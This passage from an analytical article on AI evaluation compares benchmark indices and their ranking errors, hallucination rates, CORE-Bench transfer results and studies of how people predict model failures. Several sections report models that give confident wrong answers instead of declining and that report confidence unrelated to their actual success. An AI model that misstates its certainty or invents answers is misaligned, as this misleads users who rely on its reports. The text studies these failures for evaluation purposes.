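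The two scales also measure different things. A point on the Intelligence Index does not represent one per cent of a person's work, so a three-point gap there cannot be compared directly with a 20-point gap on the freelance projects. Different organisations also ran the two tests.

Composite indices can also rank models in the wrong order for a particular kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's composite and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but that on software engineering alone Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A company choosing a model for programming by the overall score would have picked the one that did worse on Epoch AI's own software engineering tests.

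### Wrong answers and declined answers

Models with similar overall scores can also fail in different ways. AA-Omniscience, one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. The rate covers only questions the model didn't get right, so a rate of 59% does not mean 59% of its answers are wrong.

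In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 on the Intelligence Index and had a guessing rate of 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and had a guessing rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5's score of 59 was even closer to Carbon's, but its guessing rate was 50%.

These rates make a large difference to users. Carbon got 58% of the questions right. The AA-Omniscience score appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies that it got about 65% right. The results per 1,000 questions would then be roughly as follows.

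| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 653 | 173 | 173 |

Opus 5.5 gives more right answers than Carbon, but also almost four times as many wrong ones. If a right answer is worth $1, Opus 5.5 is the better choice only when a wrong answer costs less than about 57 cents. A user who can check each answer in a few seconds may prefer Opus 5.5, while one who can't check them should probably prefer Carbon.

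The difference barely affects the composite score, because avoiding guesses counts for only 5% of it. If GPT-6.2 Astra guessed as rarely as Carbon and nothing else changed, its score on the Intelligence Index would rise by about 2.4 points.

The choice of tests in the index can matter more than that. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave an earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, the same score as GPT-6 Astra, 53. Argon's guessing rate was 4% and Astra's was 50%. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests, and on the new version Argon scored 50 and Astra 57.

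All these figures are for each model's highest effort setting, called "high" for the Gemini models and "max" for the others. Many people use cheaper settings. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which cost about a tenth as much. The guessing rates come from factual questions, so they may not predict whether an agent will invent a result when a program fails to run.

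### When high scores carry over

Some good results do carry over to new work. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied CORE-Bench, in which an agent must reproduce particular results from a scientific paper using its code and data. The original tasks came from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. After Nadgir and colleagues corrected errors and removed shortcuts, the best agents still got nearly everything right.

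They then gave 12 agents 19 tasks from a different mix of fields: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. The kind of task, the grading and the setting stayed the same. The agents scored between 84% and 100%, with an average of 91%, compared with 94% on the 39 corrected tasks from the original fields. It would therefore have been correct to predict that agents with near-perfect scores would also do well in physics and engineering.

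The scores are very uncertain because there are only 19 tasks, each worth more than five percentage points. For an agent that got all 19 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 83% to 100%, and for one that got 16 right it runs from 62% to 94.5%. The results therefore can't show which agent is best in the new fields, or rule out a moderate drop.

The 12 agents were also closely related. They all used OpenAI models in the same scaffold (the program that lets a model run commands and read the results), and eight were versions of GPT-5.4 with different settings. Nadgir and colleagues also removed five tasks after finding errors in them while examining these agents' failures. This is a reasonable way to find bad tasks, but it can only raise the scores, because nobody checked the tasks the agents passed as closely. If all five had counted as failures, the range would have been 67% to 79%.

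The result is still good evidence that benchmark scores sometimes predict performance on other tasks. CORE-Bench may be a favourable case, since installing software and running somebody else's code is much the same in physics as in medicine, whereas freelance animation has far less in common with exam questions.

In the original fields, changing the scaffold affected results more than changing the subject did. GPT-5.4 scored 95% in OpenAI's scaffold and 51% in another, with the same tasks and grading. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% in each of two scaffolds, failing seven of the 39 tasks each time, but it failed only one task in both. Across all the models tested, most failures in one of these scaffolds came from wrong calculations, and most in the other came from running out of time or failing to install software.

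### How well people predict failures

In ordinary use, people choose what to ask a model partly by guessing what it can do. The tasks it gets are therefore not a random sample, and its results depend on how good those guesses are.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) told people whether one question had been answered correctly and asked how likely a correct answer to another question was. They collected about 19,000 such judgements on 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench. People generalised consistently enough that a program could learn to predict which questions they would trust a model to answer.

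The tasks and grading were ordinary, and only the choice of questions changed. When mistakes had serious consequences, stronger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them. A person who sees a model solve a hard problem may assume it can solve an easier one, because that is usually true of people. People have less reason to overestimate a weak model, since it solves fewer hard problems.

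In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and asked people how hard the questions were. Models made more mistakes on questions that people found hard, so people's sense of difficulty was of some use in predicting errors. But even on easy questions, the newer models were not reliable enough for people to stop checking their answers.

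Checking didn't solve the problem either, because people often accepted wrong answers. Newer models more often gave plausible wrong answers to difficult questions, which older models had more often avoided. Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate of 11% suggests that making models stronger doesn't have to cause this.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

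That remedy works only if a model's confidence helps predict whether it will succeed. In the CORE-Bench study, five agents succeeded in 93% of repeated runs but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident, so users can't correct for the problem by always discounting a model's confidence.

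People can also be wrong about whether a model helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on tasks chosen at random. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

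All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, except the CORE-Bench study, which included some from early 2026. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to predict, because someone who has seen a model succeed 50 times in a row has little evidence of where it will fail.

### What success rates in use can't separate

Instead of using benchmarks, a company can count how often its model succeeds at real work. This count is useful, but it depends on the tasks the model is given as well as its ability. In the invented example below, users start by giving a model mostly simple tasks, then trust a better model with more of the hard ones.

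| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on simple tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 30% | 50% |
| Score on a benchmark with equal numbers of each | 60% | 72.5% |
| Share of simple tasks in use | 90% | 50% |
| Success rate in use | 84% | 72.5% |

The newer model is better at both kinds of task, but its success rate in use is lower because users changed what they asked for. Someone comparing the last two columns might mistakenly conclude that the benchmark ranked the models incorrectly.

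The user's skill has a similar effect. An experienced programmer may describe a fault precisely and notice a bad patch early, so the same model will seem better when they use it. If the best programmers also switch to new models first, part of their success will look like an improvement in the model. New models also often arrive with better tools, and the CORE-Bench results suggest that tools alone can change a score by more than 40 points.

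Assigning tasks at random removes some of this confusion. Nadgir and colleagues had five members of their team try to reproduce results from 20 papers, and randomly assigned the papers to work with or without an agent. Work without the agent took about 2.1 times as long, and in a fifth of those sessions the researcher ran out of time after three hours. Because the assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to come from people saving the agent for the easy papers.

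Even so, the study compared using one agent with having no AI help, and the participants knew which condition they were in. The researchers measured time but not whether the final answers were right. The result seems to contradict the slowdown Becker and colleagues found, but those programmers used weaker models on code they already knew, while Nadgir and colleagues were trying to run code that was new to them. Either difference could explain the opposite results. To find out which, somebody would have to give the same agent to people who know the code and people who don't.
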